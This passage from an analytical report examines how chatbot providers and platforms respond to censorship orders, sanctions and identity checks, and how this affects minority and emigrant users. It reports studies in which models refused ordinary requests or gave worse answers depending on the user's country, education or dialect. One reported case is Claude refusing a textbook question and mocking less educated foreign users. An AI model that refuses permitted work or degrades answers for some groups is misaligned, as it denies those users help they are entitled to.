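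Withholding an account greatly slows its follower growth. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (Çetinkaya and Elmas, 2025) compared 197 withheld accounts with others that had similar numbers of followers. In the month after the block, the withheld accounts gained about 15 followers a day instead of 140, and their likes and retweets fell by about a quarter. The comparison accounts changed much less. Existing followers abroad could still read the posts, which may be why engagement fell less than follower growth.

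Companies have complied with Turkish demands more readily than with others. In the second half of 2017, Twitter complied at least partly with 24% of legal demands from Turkey, compared with about 9% from the rest of the world, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2018). In 2024, Instagram complied with 79% of Turkish removal requests and Facebook with 42%, and TikTok complied with 92% in the first half of the year, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported. These totals cover all kinds of content, including fraud and obscenity, but Meta has described some of its specific decisions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Social media companies should resist Turkish state censorship* (2025), Meta took no action on court orders about the March 2025 protests, but restricted other material that criticised the government or related to LGBTQ and feminist groups.

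Blocking orders rose sharply in 2026. Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) reports that Turkish authorities ordered blocks on at least 4,947 X accounts between September and November, more than the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD) had recorded under the main provision in over a decade. Some orders concerned gambling or obscenity, but others named journalists and LGBTI+ groups. In October X blocked the pro-Kurdish Mezopotamya Agency on national-security grounds at the request of the government's Cybersecurity Directorate. The agency opened a new account. Bianet's *Pro-Kurdish Mezopotamya Agency’s X account blocked in Turkey* (2026) notes that it was already publishing from an address numbered 45, which suggests that officials had blocked 44 others.

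The same orders can cover a chatbot's answers. In July 2025 an Ankara court ordered a block on posts in which Grok had insulted President Erdoğan.

### Vietnam, Russia and China

Vietnam pressured Facebook to restrict more posts by taking its local servers offline. State-owned telephone companies shut the servers off for about seven weeks in early 2020, and Facebook became unusable at times, according to VOA's *Facebook Agreed to Censor Posts After Vietnam Slowed Traffic, say Sources*, a Reuters report. The servers came back after Facebook agreed to restrict far more "anti-state" posts for users in Vietnam. Amnesty International's *Viet Nam* reports that Facebook's restrictions there rose from 77 items to 834 in the first half of that year.

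Meta's restrictions in Vietnam kept rising. It restricted more than 3,200 items in the first half of 2024, including a report that Vietnamese officials had been accused of sexual assault in New Zealand, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024). Meta's *Vietnam* gives a later count of more than 5,300. Legal Initiatives for Vietnam (2024), a campaign group, found that foreign platforms consistently complied with more than 90% of the government's requests.

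The clearest cases in Russia and China concern sexual minorities. Russia banned "propaganda" of non-traditional sexual relations to children in 2013 and extended the ban to adults in 2022. In 2024, after a warning from the regulator Roskomnadzor, the language-learning app Duolingo removed references to such relationships from its Russian service. In November 2025, Apple removed the gay dating apps Blued and Finka from its mainland Chinese store after the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered it to. Duolingo's case is closer to a chatbot's, because Russian learners could keep using the app without noticing that its examples no longer included families with two mothers.

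### An order not to discuss a minority's language

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states, is the main international standard for such restrictions. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek and receive information of all kinds. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this as requiring legality, a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.

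Suppose a regulator emails a chatbot company and orders it to stop its chatbot from discussing campaigns for minority-language schools. The regulator cites a statute against "content harmful to national unity".

To be legal, the restriction needs a published rule precise enough for people to know what it forbids. A statute against anything harmful to national unity lets the official decide case by case, so an order based on it probably fails this requirement, and an order emailed without any statute behind it certainly does.

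Suppose parliament replaces the statute with a precise ban on promoting such schools. The government then has to show that the ban serves a legitimate aim, and the treaty does not list national unity as one. If an armed group has taken up the language campaign and is attacking officials, the government might rely on public order instead. The treaty permits that aim, provided it is the government's real one.

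To accept that a restriction is necessary, the Committee expects a government to show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the threat. Recruitment messages that a chatbot writes for the armed group might meet that standard, but an explanation of how to petition a school board seems very unlikely to.

Proportionality requires the least intrusive measure that would work. A ban on the whole subject would also block a pupil's request for help with history homework and a parent's question about enrolment. A ban on recruiting for the armed group or inciting violence would serve the same aim, and most chatbots already refuse such requests everywhere. The Committee reasoned similarly in *Ballantyne v. Canada* (1993), after Quebec banned outdoor commercial signs in English to protect French. It found the ban unnecessary, since Quebec could have required signs in both languages.

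Article 27 separately protects the right of people who belong to ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language with other members of their group. A government could argue that the order does not restrict this right, because talking about a language is not quite the same as using it. That argument would be weak if parents could no longer find out how to get their children taught in the language, and it would fail if the order also stopped the chatbot from answering in it. Unlike Article 19, Article 27 does not list aims that justify a restriction.

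The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects minorities unevenly. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Turkey accepted Article 27 only as far as it fits the Turkish constitution and the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, under which Turkey recognises non-Muslim minorities but not Kurds. The treaty binds states, not companies. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) ask companies to honour human rights as far as they can when local law conflicts with those rights, but no court enforces the principles.

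### What a national average leaves out

A provider can also disadvantage a minority without being ordered to, by adapting a model to a country's values. It first has to measure those values, usually with opinion surveys.

GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023, contains 2,556 questions from two international surveys. For each question it records the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer. The researchers put the same question to a model and work out how likely it is to choose each answer. The model's similarity to the country is

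similarity = (1/n) × Σ (1 − distance between the model's shares and the country's shares)

where n is the number of questions. The measure, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of shares are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a country's population, and 90% of the minority and 15% of the majority support state schools in the minority's language. Then 30% of the country supports these schools (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30) and 70% opposes them. The table shows how similar two models are to each group on this question.

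| Model's answers | Whole country | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" 70% of the time, "yes" 30% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Always "no" | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

The model in the top row has a perfect score for the country, yet it would answer "no" seven times in ten when a member of the minority asked for its view. If the minority and the majority were each split 70 to 30, a model with the same score would represent both groups equally well. The national figures are identical in the two cases, so nobody can tell them apart without a breakdown by group.

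PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, links each score for an AI model's answer to the background of the person who gave it. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 models and scored their answers from 1 to 100. A developer who averages the scores loses the information about who gave them. If 70% of users give one answer 80 points and the other 30% give it 20, its average is 62. An even-handed answer that everyone scores at 60 would rank lower, although the minority's score for it is three times as high. PRISM's participants also came from an online recruitment site and mostly wrote in English, so a rural minority is unlikely to appear in the dataset.

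Taras, Steel and Kirkman estimated in 2016, from several hundred earlier studies, that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that respondents' preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. A developer that changed a model's typical answer for each country would still miss much of this variation.

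A model could avoid the problem on disputed questions by describing the disagreement instead of taking a side. In the example, it could say that most people oppose the schools, that most of the minority want them, and why. That works for opinions, but a user who wants help writing a petition needs the model to help argue her side. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Chinese models usually refused such help when the city was Chinese.

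### Minority languages

Speakers of small languages often get a weaker model to begin with. *MiLiC-Eval*, a 2025 benchmark by Chen Zhang and colleagues, tests models in Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian as minorities in China write them. The open models did badly, especially on tasks that depend on grammar. The writing system is part of the problem. Mongolian speakers in China use a traditional vertical script, while people in Mongolia mostly write in Cyrillic, so text from Mongolia is of limited help.

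A model's weak skills in a language could sometimes help users escape a restriction, as DeepSeek-R1's lighter censorship in Korean and Farsi suggests. But users who escape this way still get poor answers, and if they switch to the majority language for better ones, the restriction applies again. The disadvantage also extends beyond conversation if CrowdStrike was right that R1 wrote less secure code for Tibetan and Uyghur customers.

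### Staying or withdrawing

When a government demands restrictions of this kind, a provider can comply, leave the country, or refuse and wait to be blocked. The case for complying is that people lose less. In 2012 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, supported Twitter's new tool for blocking posts by country because the company had previously removed them for everyone, according to EDRi's *Geolocation censorship to be applied by Twitter*. Facebook had more than 65 million users in Vietnam in 2020 and was the main place there for both political dissent and online trade. Elon Musk gave a similar reason in May 2023, when X blocked several accounts just before Turkey's election under threat of slower service, according to *Turkey ranks second globally in requests for content removal from X*, a report by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group founded by exiled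 Turkish journalists.

The strongest evidence for staying in a country that requires censorship is that users may otherwise switch to a stricter local product. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine in 2010 and redirected users to Hong Kong, and the domestic company Baidu took most of the market. Fifteen years later, Baidu's chatbot was the strictest of the five that Ablove and colleagues tested. If OpenAI left a country over one forbidden subject, minority users there could end up with a local chatbot that avoids many more.

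The strongest evidence for refusing is that demands tend to grow once a company gives in. Twitter rejected all 16 requests Turkey made before 2014. Turkey then blocked the site for about two weeks, and Twitter began to comply. BuzzFeed News counted 186 requests in the first half of 2014 and more than 2,700 in the first half of 2017. Vietnam's restrictions followed the same pattern. Neither government had much reason to ask less often, but this doesn't prove that compliance caused the growth, because Turkey also had a coup attempt and a war with the PKK in those years, and Twitter went on rejecting most requests.

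Refusing to comply has sometimes worked. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 over articles about its role in Syria. Wikipedia kept the articles, Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled the block unlawful in December 2019, and access returned the next month. But Turkish readers had gone without the encyclopaedia for almost three years, and Wikipedia had no advertising income there to lose. A company could not expect a similar ruling in Vietnam, where the courts answer to the ruling party.

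The harm done by banning a subject depends largely on how central it is to the people affected. A chatbot that can't discuss a king's marriage is still useful to nearly everyone. If it can't discuss Kurdish politics, it may still help a Kurdish user with tax forms, but it also gives her classmates an account of their country that leaves out her concerns. Revenue also affects whether companies accept such bans, although they prefer to talk about the benefits to users. Amnesty International's *Big Tech’s censorship shame in Viet Nam* (2020) argued that revenue explained why Facebook and Google valued access to Vietnam, and that the companies should protect free expression whatever local law requires.

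Some people think companies shouldn't resist at all. Countries disagree about speech, and an elected parliament has a better claim to decide than executives in California. Germany and France ban Nazi propaganda with wide public support, and Twitter used the same withholding tool there. BuzzFeed News found 758 accounts withheld in Germany, more than the 721 in Turkey, and many of those in Germany and France promoted white supremacy. Anyone who approves of the German blocks can't object to withholding in principle.

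This argument justifies many local rules, but it is weakest for rules aimed at a minority, because a minority can't outvote the majority. In *Bayev v. Russia* (2017), Russia told the European Court of Human Rights that most Russians disapproved of homosexuality. The court answered that a minority's rights can't depend on the majority's acceptance, and ruled against the propaganda law. The argument also doesn't cover Vietnam, which holds no competitive elections, or the many Turkish orders that come from agencies rather than parliament.

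### Safeguards

A provider that stays can still limit the damage. The table compares four safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a written order that cites a law | Stops informal pressure and creates something to appeal against | Courts under government control will supply the paper |
| Apply the narrowest restriction | Keeps neighbouring subjects open | A narrow rule can still cover what matters most |
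| Publish every order | Lets outsiders count and compare | Some orders are secret |
| Fix a floor of content never withheld | Tells governments in advance what they can't get | The provider must be willing to lose the country |

Written orders have made a difference in Turkey, where the telecommunications authority could demand a block but then had 24 hours to obtain a court order. If no order came, Twitter sometimes restored the material, including the account of a well-known political party in 2016. In October 2026, journalists' federations were still asking X to refuse orders made outside regular court proceedings, according to The News International's *X faces pressure to reject Turkey’s broad requests to block accounts* (2026).

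Twitter's experience also shows that the scope of a block matters. Blocking an account, unlike blocking a single post, hides everything its owner has written and will write. Banning a subject is the chatbot equivalent of blocking an account. A provider could instead withhold one unlawful claim and answer the rest of the question, as OpenAI's promise to label legal omissions seems to assume. Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* describes a legal and human-rights review after which the company may ask for clarification or take no action on a demand that is too broad. Meta's high rate of compliance in Vietnam suggests that such a review achieves little when the government can switch off the service.

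Publishing orders is more useful if outsiders can check the list. İFÖD found the platforms' Turkish reports too thin for that. *The Illusion of Transparency and the Digital Obedience Regime*, by İFÖD, notes that LinkedIn published a report in only one of nine periods and stated that it had received no requests. Independent monitors face obstacles too, and in October 2026 the authorities blocked one monitor's X account, according to Bianet's *Turkey bans online censorship monitor’s X account* (2026).

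Twitter attached a list of countries to the data for each withheld post, and researchers used it to make their counts. The post's author also gets an email and can appeal. A chatbot's answer has no such list and no author to notify, so the provider would need to publish the rule itself, the order behind it and sample questions it affects. Researchers and the minority's own organisations could then test the result.

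The most direct protection for minorities is a floor, a set of guarantees that local rules cannot remove. OpenAI's fixed limits on localisation already include a ban on excluding people from civic life, but a useful floor would be more specific. It might guarantee that a chatbot will always acknowledge that a minority and its language exist, explain users' legal rights and how to find a lawyer, and give everyone the same health and safety information. Few governments would openly demand the removal of these guarantees, so they may be easy to keep in most countries. They would be hardest to keep where a government denies that the minority exists, because the provider would have to accept being blocked there.

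## Diaspora users and rules that follow people abroad

A Kurdish teacher who moves from Diyarbakır to Berlin can read posts that X withholds in Turkey, because X applies those restrictions by the reader's location. Other emigrants keep the old restrictions because the service ties its rules to something they still have, such as a phone number. Companies in the new country may also treat emigrants as if they had never left the old one. If someone from Shanghai moves to Toronto, a Chinese app may censor her because of her old phone number, and an American company may distrust her because of her passport.

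### WeChat and the number used at registration

Tencent's WeChat is the main messaging app in China, and emigrants need it to talk to their families. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested the app's censorship in *One App, Two Systems* (2016). The researchers registered accounts with mainland Chinese, Canadian and American phone numbers, sent sensitive words between them in one-to-one and group chats, and recorded which messages arrived. In one test, a mainland account sent a group the Chinese name of a museum commemorating the 1989 Tiananmen killings, and neither the Canadian nor the American account received it. The message got through when the researchers split up the phrase.

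WeChat filtered keywords only for accounts registered with mainland numbers, but it kept filtering those accounts' messages after the user linked a foreign number or travelled. It no longer notified senders when it blocked a message. Jason Ng, one of the researchers, told the Hartford Business Journal that filtering by phone number let WeChat reach Chinese users whether or not they had a VPN. He said in the Munk School's *Researchers expose censorship on popular chat app WeChat* that it was unclear whether Tencent meant the filter to persist after a change of number.

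In *WeChat*, Citizen Lab director Deibert put the number of overseas Chinese at roughly 50 million. That is an upper limit on the number of people affected, since many of them never had a mainland phone number.

In September 2021 Tencent began asking people who had replaced a mainland number with a foreign one to choose between WeChat's international terms and those of Weixin, the mainland version of the app. Citizen Lab's experiments were earlier, so they don't show whether people who chose the international terms avoided censorship. Even if they did, WeChat would still censor their conversations with relatives who have mainland accounts. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) explains that WeChat checks anything sent to or from a mainland account, so a daughter in Toronto with a Canadian account can't send her mother in Chengdu a forbidden picture.

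The rules also affect what emigrants can read about their new country. In December 2020 WeChat removed a message to Chinese Australians from Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison. He was responding to a doctored picture of an Australian soldier that a Chinese official had posted on Twitter.

Banning WeChat would not help diaspora users much. In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on the app in the United States, and a group of American users sued. A federal judge suspended the ban that September, partly because many Chinese speakers had no real substitute, and President Biden withdrew the order in 2021.

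### Files sent between accounts registered abroad

*We Chat, They Watch* tested whether WeChat also examined files shared only between non-mainland accounts. The researchers relied on a delay in WeChat's filter. WeChat can instantly block a file if its hash, a short code computed from its contents, is on a blacklist. A new file isn't on the list, so WeChat has to analyse it first, and the first copy normally gets through.

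Between November 2019 and January 2020, the researchers created politically sensitive images and documents that were new to WeChat and sent them between two accounts registered outside China. They then sent the same files to a mainland account, and WeChat blocked them at once. NDTV reports that one test file was a cartoon of Liu Xiaobo. Only foreign accounts had exchanged the files before, so WeChat must have analysed them in those chats and added their hashes to the blacklist.

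This is strong evidence for images and documents, though it doesn't cover typed messages. Android Police (2020) adds that flagged files feed the machine-learning system behind the filter. The experiment shows that the blacklist grew, but it could not detect training directly. According to the Inquirer's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020), Tencent replied that content shared among international users is private. That doesn't explain how the blacklist came to include files that only international accounts had sent. The researchers had also read WeChat's policies and questioned its representatives without getting a clear explanation.

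An emigrant who shares a protest photograph with a friend in Vancouver may therefore help to stop it from reaching anyone in China.

### Chatbots from home

Chinese AI companies don't publish how many of their users are emigrants, but emigrants have obvious reasons to use these chatbots, including the chatbots' good Chinese and familiar references. Emigrants are also likely to run into the restrictions more often than their neighbours, because Chinese models refuse political requests about Chinese cities far more often than those about foreign cities. Liu and colleagues found that this gap stayed at about 62 percentage points after they controlled for the topic and type of request. In English, the models refused 86% of requests about Chinese cities and 24% of those about foreign cities. At those rates, if 40% of an emigrant's political requests concerned China, compared with 2% of her Canadian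 neighbour's, the models would refuse about 49% of hers (0.4 × 86 + 0.6 × 24) and 25% of his.

What she types also puts her at greater risk. DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, where companies must help the police and security agencies, and she may have parents there. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, counted 1,219 physical attacks by 48 governments on people abroad between 2014 and 2024, including killings, abductions, assaults and unlawful deportations. China was responsible for more of them than any other government. The count excludes hacking, online threats and pressure on relatives at home, which are far easier to carry out and harder to document. In 2022 Citizen Lab interviewed 18 exiles and activists in Canada who had experienced digital intimidation. Some had cut back their activism or their contact with people at home, though 18 interviews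 can't show how common that is.

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The operators said the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities.

Using an American service instead does not completely remove the danger. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as a Saudi agent. He had looked up the private details of the kingdom's critics. An AI company that holds a dissident's conversations and a scan of her passport is a more attractive target than Twitter was.

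### Slack in 2018

In December 2018 Slack, a messaging service for workplaces, closed accounts that it linked to countries under American sanctions, including accounts belonging to Iranians who had left Iran years before. SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018) reports closures in Finland, Canada and the United States. Some users had only visited Iran or North Korea, and one said she had lost her account for legally visiting Cuba many years earlier.

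Slack looked at IP addresses from past connections. Neowin's *Slack bans multiple users with links to Iran despite living abroad already* quotes the company as saying it closed an entire workspace if the main owner had an address in an embargoed country. So a research group in Vancouver could lose its messages because its founder once logged in from her parents' flat in Tehran.

Slack gave users no warning, and many concluded that it was judging them by ethnicity. 9to5Mac quotes a doctoral student in Canada who had no teammates in Iran and asked, "what's their source of info on my ethnicity?" Slack said it had no information on ethnicity and used only IP data. But Iranian emigrants are much more likely than other people in Canada to have connected from Iran, so a rule based on past IP addresses affected them as a rule based on origin would have. One user, Saleh, told Packt Hub that many researchers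 and emigrants outside Iran had received the same email.

Slack apologised within days and restored most of the accounts, but would not tell the press how many it had closed, according to the Associated Press' *Slack* (2018). Engadget's *Slack apologizes for 'mistakenly' banning people who had visited Iran* (2018) reports that Slack would in future block connections from embargoed countries but leave the accounts open, so a traveller could log in again after going home. The new rule still relies on the IP address, but only that of the current connection.

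### GitHub in 2019

In July 2019 GitHub restricted users in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other sanctioned places. They lost private projects and paid accounts but kept public projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub Blocks Iran, Syria and Crimea-Based Users*. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the restrictions depended on "place of residence and location, not on nationality or heritage".

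GitHub used IP addresses and payment history to decide whom to restrict, and *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* adds that it also used other information linking a user to a sanctioned place. Some Iranians living abroad said that GitHub had restricted them too. TechSpot's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers* describes a developer in Crimea who could not download his data. People in his position could recover a private project only by making it public, which let anyone copy it.

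GitHub set up an appeal process and then, in January 2021, obtained a licence from the US Treasury to serve developers in Iran. GitHub says the licence now covers people located or resident there, and that its cloud services are generally available in Cuba as well. An Iranian programmer in Helsinki is therefore much less likely to lose access because of an old address in Tehran, since GitHub is now allowed to serve her in either city.

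### Why sanctions law leads to over-blocking

The American embargo on Iran bans supplying services to Iran or its government, but not to an Iranian who has settled in Finland. Companies still turn such people away because refusing a lawful customer usually costs them only that customer's business, while serving someone in Iran can bring a civil fine even if the company did not know the customer was there. In 2025 the maximum fine was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

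A company that thought only about money would refuse a customer when

p × q × F > m

where p is the chance that the customer is really covered by the sanctions, q is the chance that the government finds out and imposes a fine, F is the fine, and m is the yearly profit from the customer. Suppose that F is $378,000 and q is one in 1,000, so that q × F is $378. If a free user brings in $1 a year, the company refuses her once the chance that she is in Iran exceeds one in 378, or about 0.26%. A single old IP address could be enough. If a customer brings in $200 a year, the company keeps him until the chance exceeds 53%. The numbers are invented and actual fines are often far below the maximum, but the formula shows why free users suffer most from weak evidence. It has no term for what the user loses.

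Governments can correct this by letting companies serve more customers. A specific licence, such as GitHub's, permits one company to do something that sanctions forbid, while a general licence permits everyone to do it without applying. The Treasury has issued general licences for internet communication with Iranians for more than a decade, but they used to cover only "personal" communications, and a company could hardly tell whether a chat between two colleagues was personal. In September 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, the Treasury issued General License D-2, which dropped that condition and added services such as video calls, online learning and automatic translation.

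OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. The licence doesn't mention chatbots, and a lawyer could argue either way on whether asking one for a recipe counts as communication over the internet. A general licence allows companies to offer a service but doesn't require them to, and OpenAI still doesn't offer ChatGPT in Iran. Emigrants would benefit more from a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from fines if it made reasonable checks on where a customer lives. The company could then ignore an old address in Tehran without risking a $377,700 fine.

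### Passport checks on Claude

The complaints from Russian and Chinese passport holders about Claude's identity checks resemble the Slack closures, but the evidence for them is much weaker, because Slack admitted its mistake and Anthropic has not commented.

In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), a Russian subscriber living in New Zealand on a four-year visa says Anthropic closed his account as soon as he uploaded his passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported the same. One received a letter saying automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of a policy violation, without naming the violation.

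Reports from Chinese citizens vary more. EconoTimes describes one subscriber who passed the passport check but later lost access. Another passed on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November. Anthropic had released no totals by that date, so outsiders could not work out how common such cases were.

These stories come from posts on Reddit, X and Telegram. Meduza and Tech Times UK both report the case of the subscriber in New Zealand, so the two articles are not independent evidence about him.

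A third possible explanation, besides a nationality rule or an earlier connection from an unsupported country, is that Anthropic treats a passport as evidence of where its holder lives. Meduza reports that the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. If Anthropic does treat passports this way, it may be using the wrong document to apply its location rule, since a passport shows citizenship but is weak evidence of residence. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many people from each country passed and failed the check, with separate figures for those it had already flagged and those it chose at random.

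Some users blame their bans on the language they write in. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans, describes a user in mainland China who at first wrote to Claude only in English for fear of discovery, then relaxed and switched to Chinese. Anthropic eventually closed his account because it thought he was under 18. The article also notes that Claude now has an interface in simplified Chinese and accepts UnionPay cards. Anthropic would be unlikely to add either if it treated Chinese as a sign of evasion, though language could still be one signal among many.

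### Models that know where a user comes from

An emigrant who keeps her account may still get worse answers if the model has information about her origin. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with and without a short biography of the user before each question. The table gives Claude's accuracy on the 1,000 school science questions, averaged over the biographies of a man and a woman from each country. Without a biography, it was 95.6%.

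| User's country | Highly educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| China | 95.5% | 83.8% |
| Iran | 92.1% | 80.0% |

Country mattered much more for the less educated users. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography, and sometimes mocked their English. When a user described as a Russian villager asked a textbook question about nuclear weapons, Claude said it could not discuss bombs, though it answered the same question without the biography. GPT-4 almost never refused, and neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3 showed significant differences between countries for educated users.

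Much of this may not apply to emigrants. The Iranian student in the biographies attends the University of Tehran and the Russian lives in his village, so the models may have reacted to where these people were. The researchers used a language model to help write the biographies of less educated people, which they admit are caricatures. The person most like an emigrant is Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who studied in Cambridge. Claude's refusal rate for highly educated foreigners like her was 3.8%, almost the same as without a biography.

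All three models are now old. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 recent ones, half American and half Chinese, and gave the user's country in the system prompt. Most of the requests were about gaining or taking power, such as in a workplace or a government. The rest were controls that a cautious model might also decline, such as requests for dark fiction or a one-sided argument on a divisive issue. The models refused users from China more often than users from the United States in every category. On the control requests, the odds of a refusal were 1.37 times as high for users from China, so a model that refused American users 20% of the time would refuse Chinese users about 25.5% of the time.

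That difference is large enough to notice over a few dozen borderline requests, but not on ordinary questions, which models rarely refuse. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which in a smaller test lowered refusals, and their country field could mean nationality or location. A model that read it as location might have answered as if Chinese rules applied.

Evidence from smaller open models is mixed. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of them with 15 personas defined by race, religion, gender or disability, and found that personas affected refusals less in more capable models. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. But refusals rose from Google's first Gemma models to Gemma 2. The study did not test nationality.

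A model may also treat a stated identity differently from one it could infer from dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models the same prompts with either a statement such as "I'm Singaporean" or an instruction written in Singapore English or African American English. Stating an identity made refusals more likely for Black users, while using dialect nearly eliminated refusals. Answers to the dialect prompts were less filtered and more negative, especially on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect themselves, in a single line, so real speakers might get different results.

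Chatbots with memory can retain what users say about their origins. If an emigrant once mentions her birthplace while asking about a visa, the model may still have access to that detail months later when she asks about chemistry.

### Letting people change their country

The simplest way to help emigrants is to let them update the country on their account. How many more evaders this lets through depends on the proof that the provider asks for. In the invented service with five million users, blocking accounts registered in country R as well as IP addresses there let 5,000 evaders through and wrongly blocked 60,000 people. Suppose that 30,000 of those 60,000 are emigrants with old accounts, that 80% of them can prove their new address, and that 10% of the 45,000 evaders stopped by the account check can fake such proof. Letting people update their country would then unblock 24,000 emigrants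 and let 4,500 more evaders through, for a total of 9,500.

| Policy on account country | Escapes | Over-blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at registration | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Change with proof of residence | 9,500 | 36,000 |
| Change on request | 50,000 | 30,000 |

Asking for proof frees 24,000 emigrants and lets in 4,500 evaders, or about five emigrants for each evader. Allowing changes on request frees only 6,000 more emigrants and lets in 40,500 more evaders, because everyone who wants to get around the rule will change the setting. A provider could reasonably choose the middle policy for a chatbot and the first policy for a tool that does serious harm if misused.

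### Judging by residence

A tenancy agreement, a local phone contract or a residence permit is better evidence of where someone lives than a passport, and a year of connections from Auckland is nearly as good as those documents. The New Zealand subscriber might have kept his account if Anthropic had given his visa or connection history more weight than his passport.

A residence test admits people who have gone home but kept a lease abroad, and it does not stop paid stand-ins. Chinese resellers have responded to Claude's identity checks by using synthetic documents and by looking for real people to pass them, according to *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026). A Filipino stand-in living in Manila passes both a residence test and a nationality test, so adding a nationality test turns away emigrants and still misses resellers who use such stand-ins.

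### Refugees' documents

Some emigrants can't produce the usual identity documents. In September 2023 Belarus stopped renewing passports at its embassies, so a Belarusian exile whose passport expires would have to go back to the country she fled to renew it. Recognised refugees can get a travel document from their host state under the 1951 Refugee Convention. Anthropic accepts original photo documents issued by most governments, according to its page *Identity verification on Claude*. These seem to include refugee travel documents, although the page's examples are passports, driving licences and national identity cards. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper documents, which are all that many asylum seekers have while they wait for a decision.

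Adding refugee travel documents to the list would let in almost no evaders, because they are about as hard to forge as passports. Paper certificates are easier to fake. A provider could accept one together with another sign of residence, such as a local phone contract, and limit the account until the holder gets a permanent document. Refugees may also need a way to prove where they live without giving the provider a scan, since a leak could reach the government they escaped. A verification company could confirm that someone lives in a supported country and delete the document, so the provider stores only a yes or no.

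### Leaving language and birthplace out

Chinese is an official language in Taiwan and Singapore, and Russian is widely spoken in Latvia and Israel. Suppose a million people who appear to be in supported countries write to a service in Chinese, and 50,000 of them are really in mainland China on a VPN. Closing all million accounts would shut out 19 legitimate users for each evader. If the service ignored language, other signals could still catch the 50,000. A language check would also miss careful users who write in English, as the user in 袁's article did.

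If a service enforces its location rules elsewhere, for instance through the account, it can keep a user's origin out of the system prompt and the model's memory without letting any more users escape those rules. The model would lose some useful context. For example, a Filipino nurse in Rome who asks about voting may mean the election in the Philippines, but the model can ask her which election she means.
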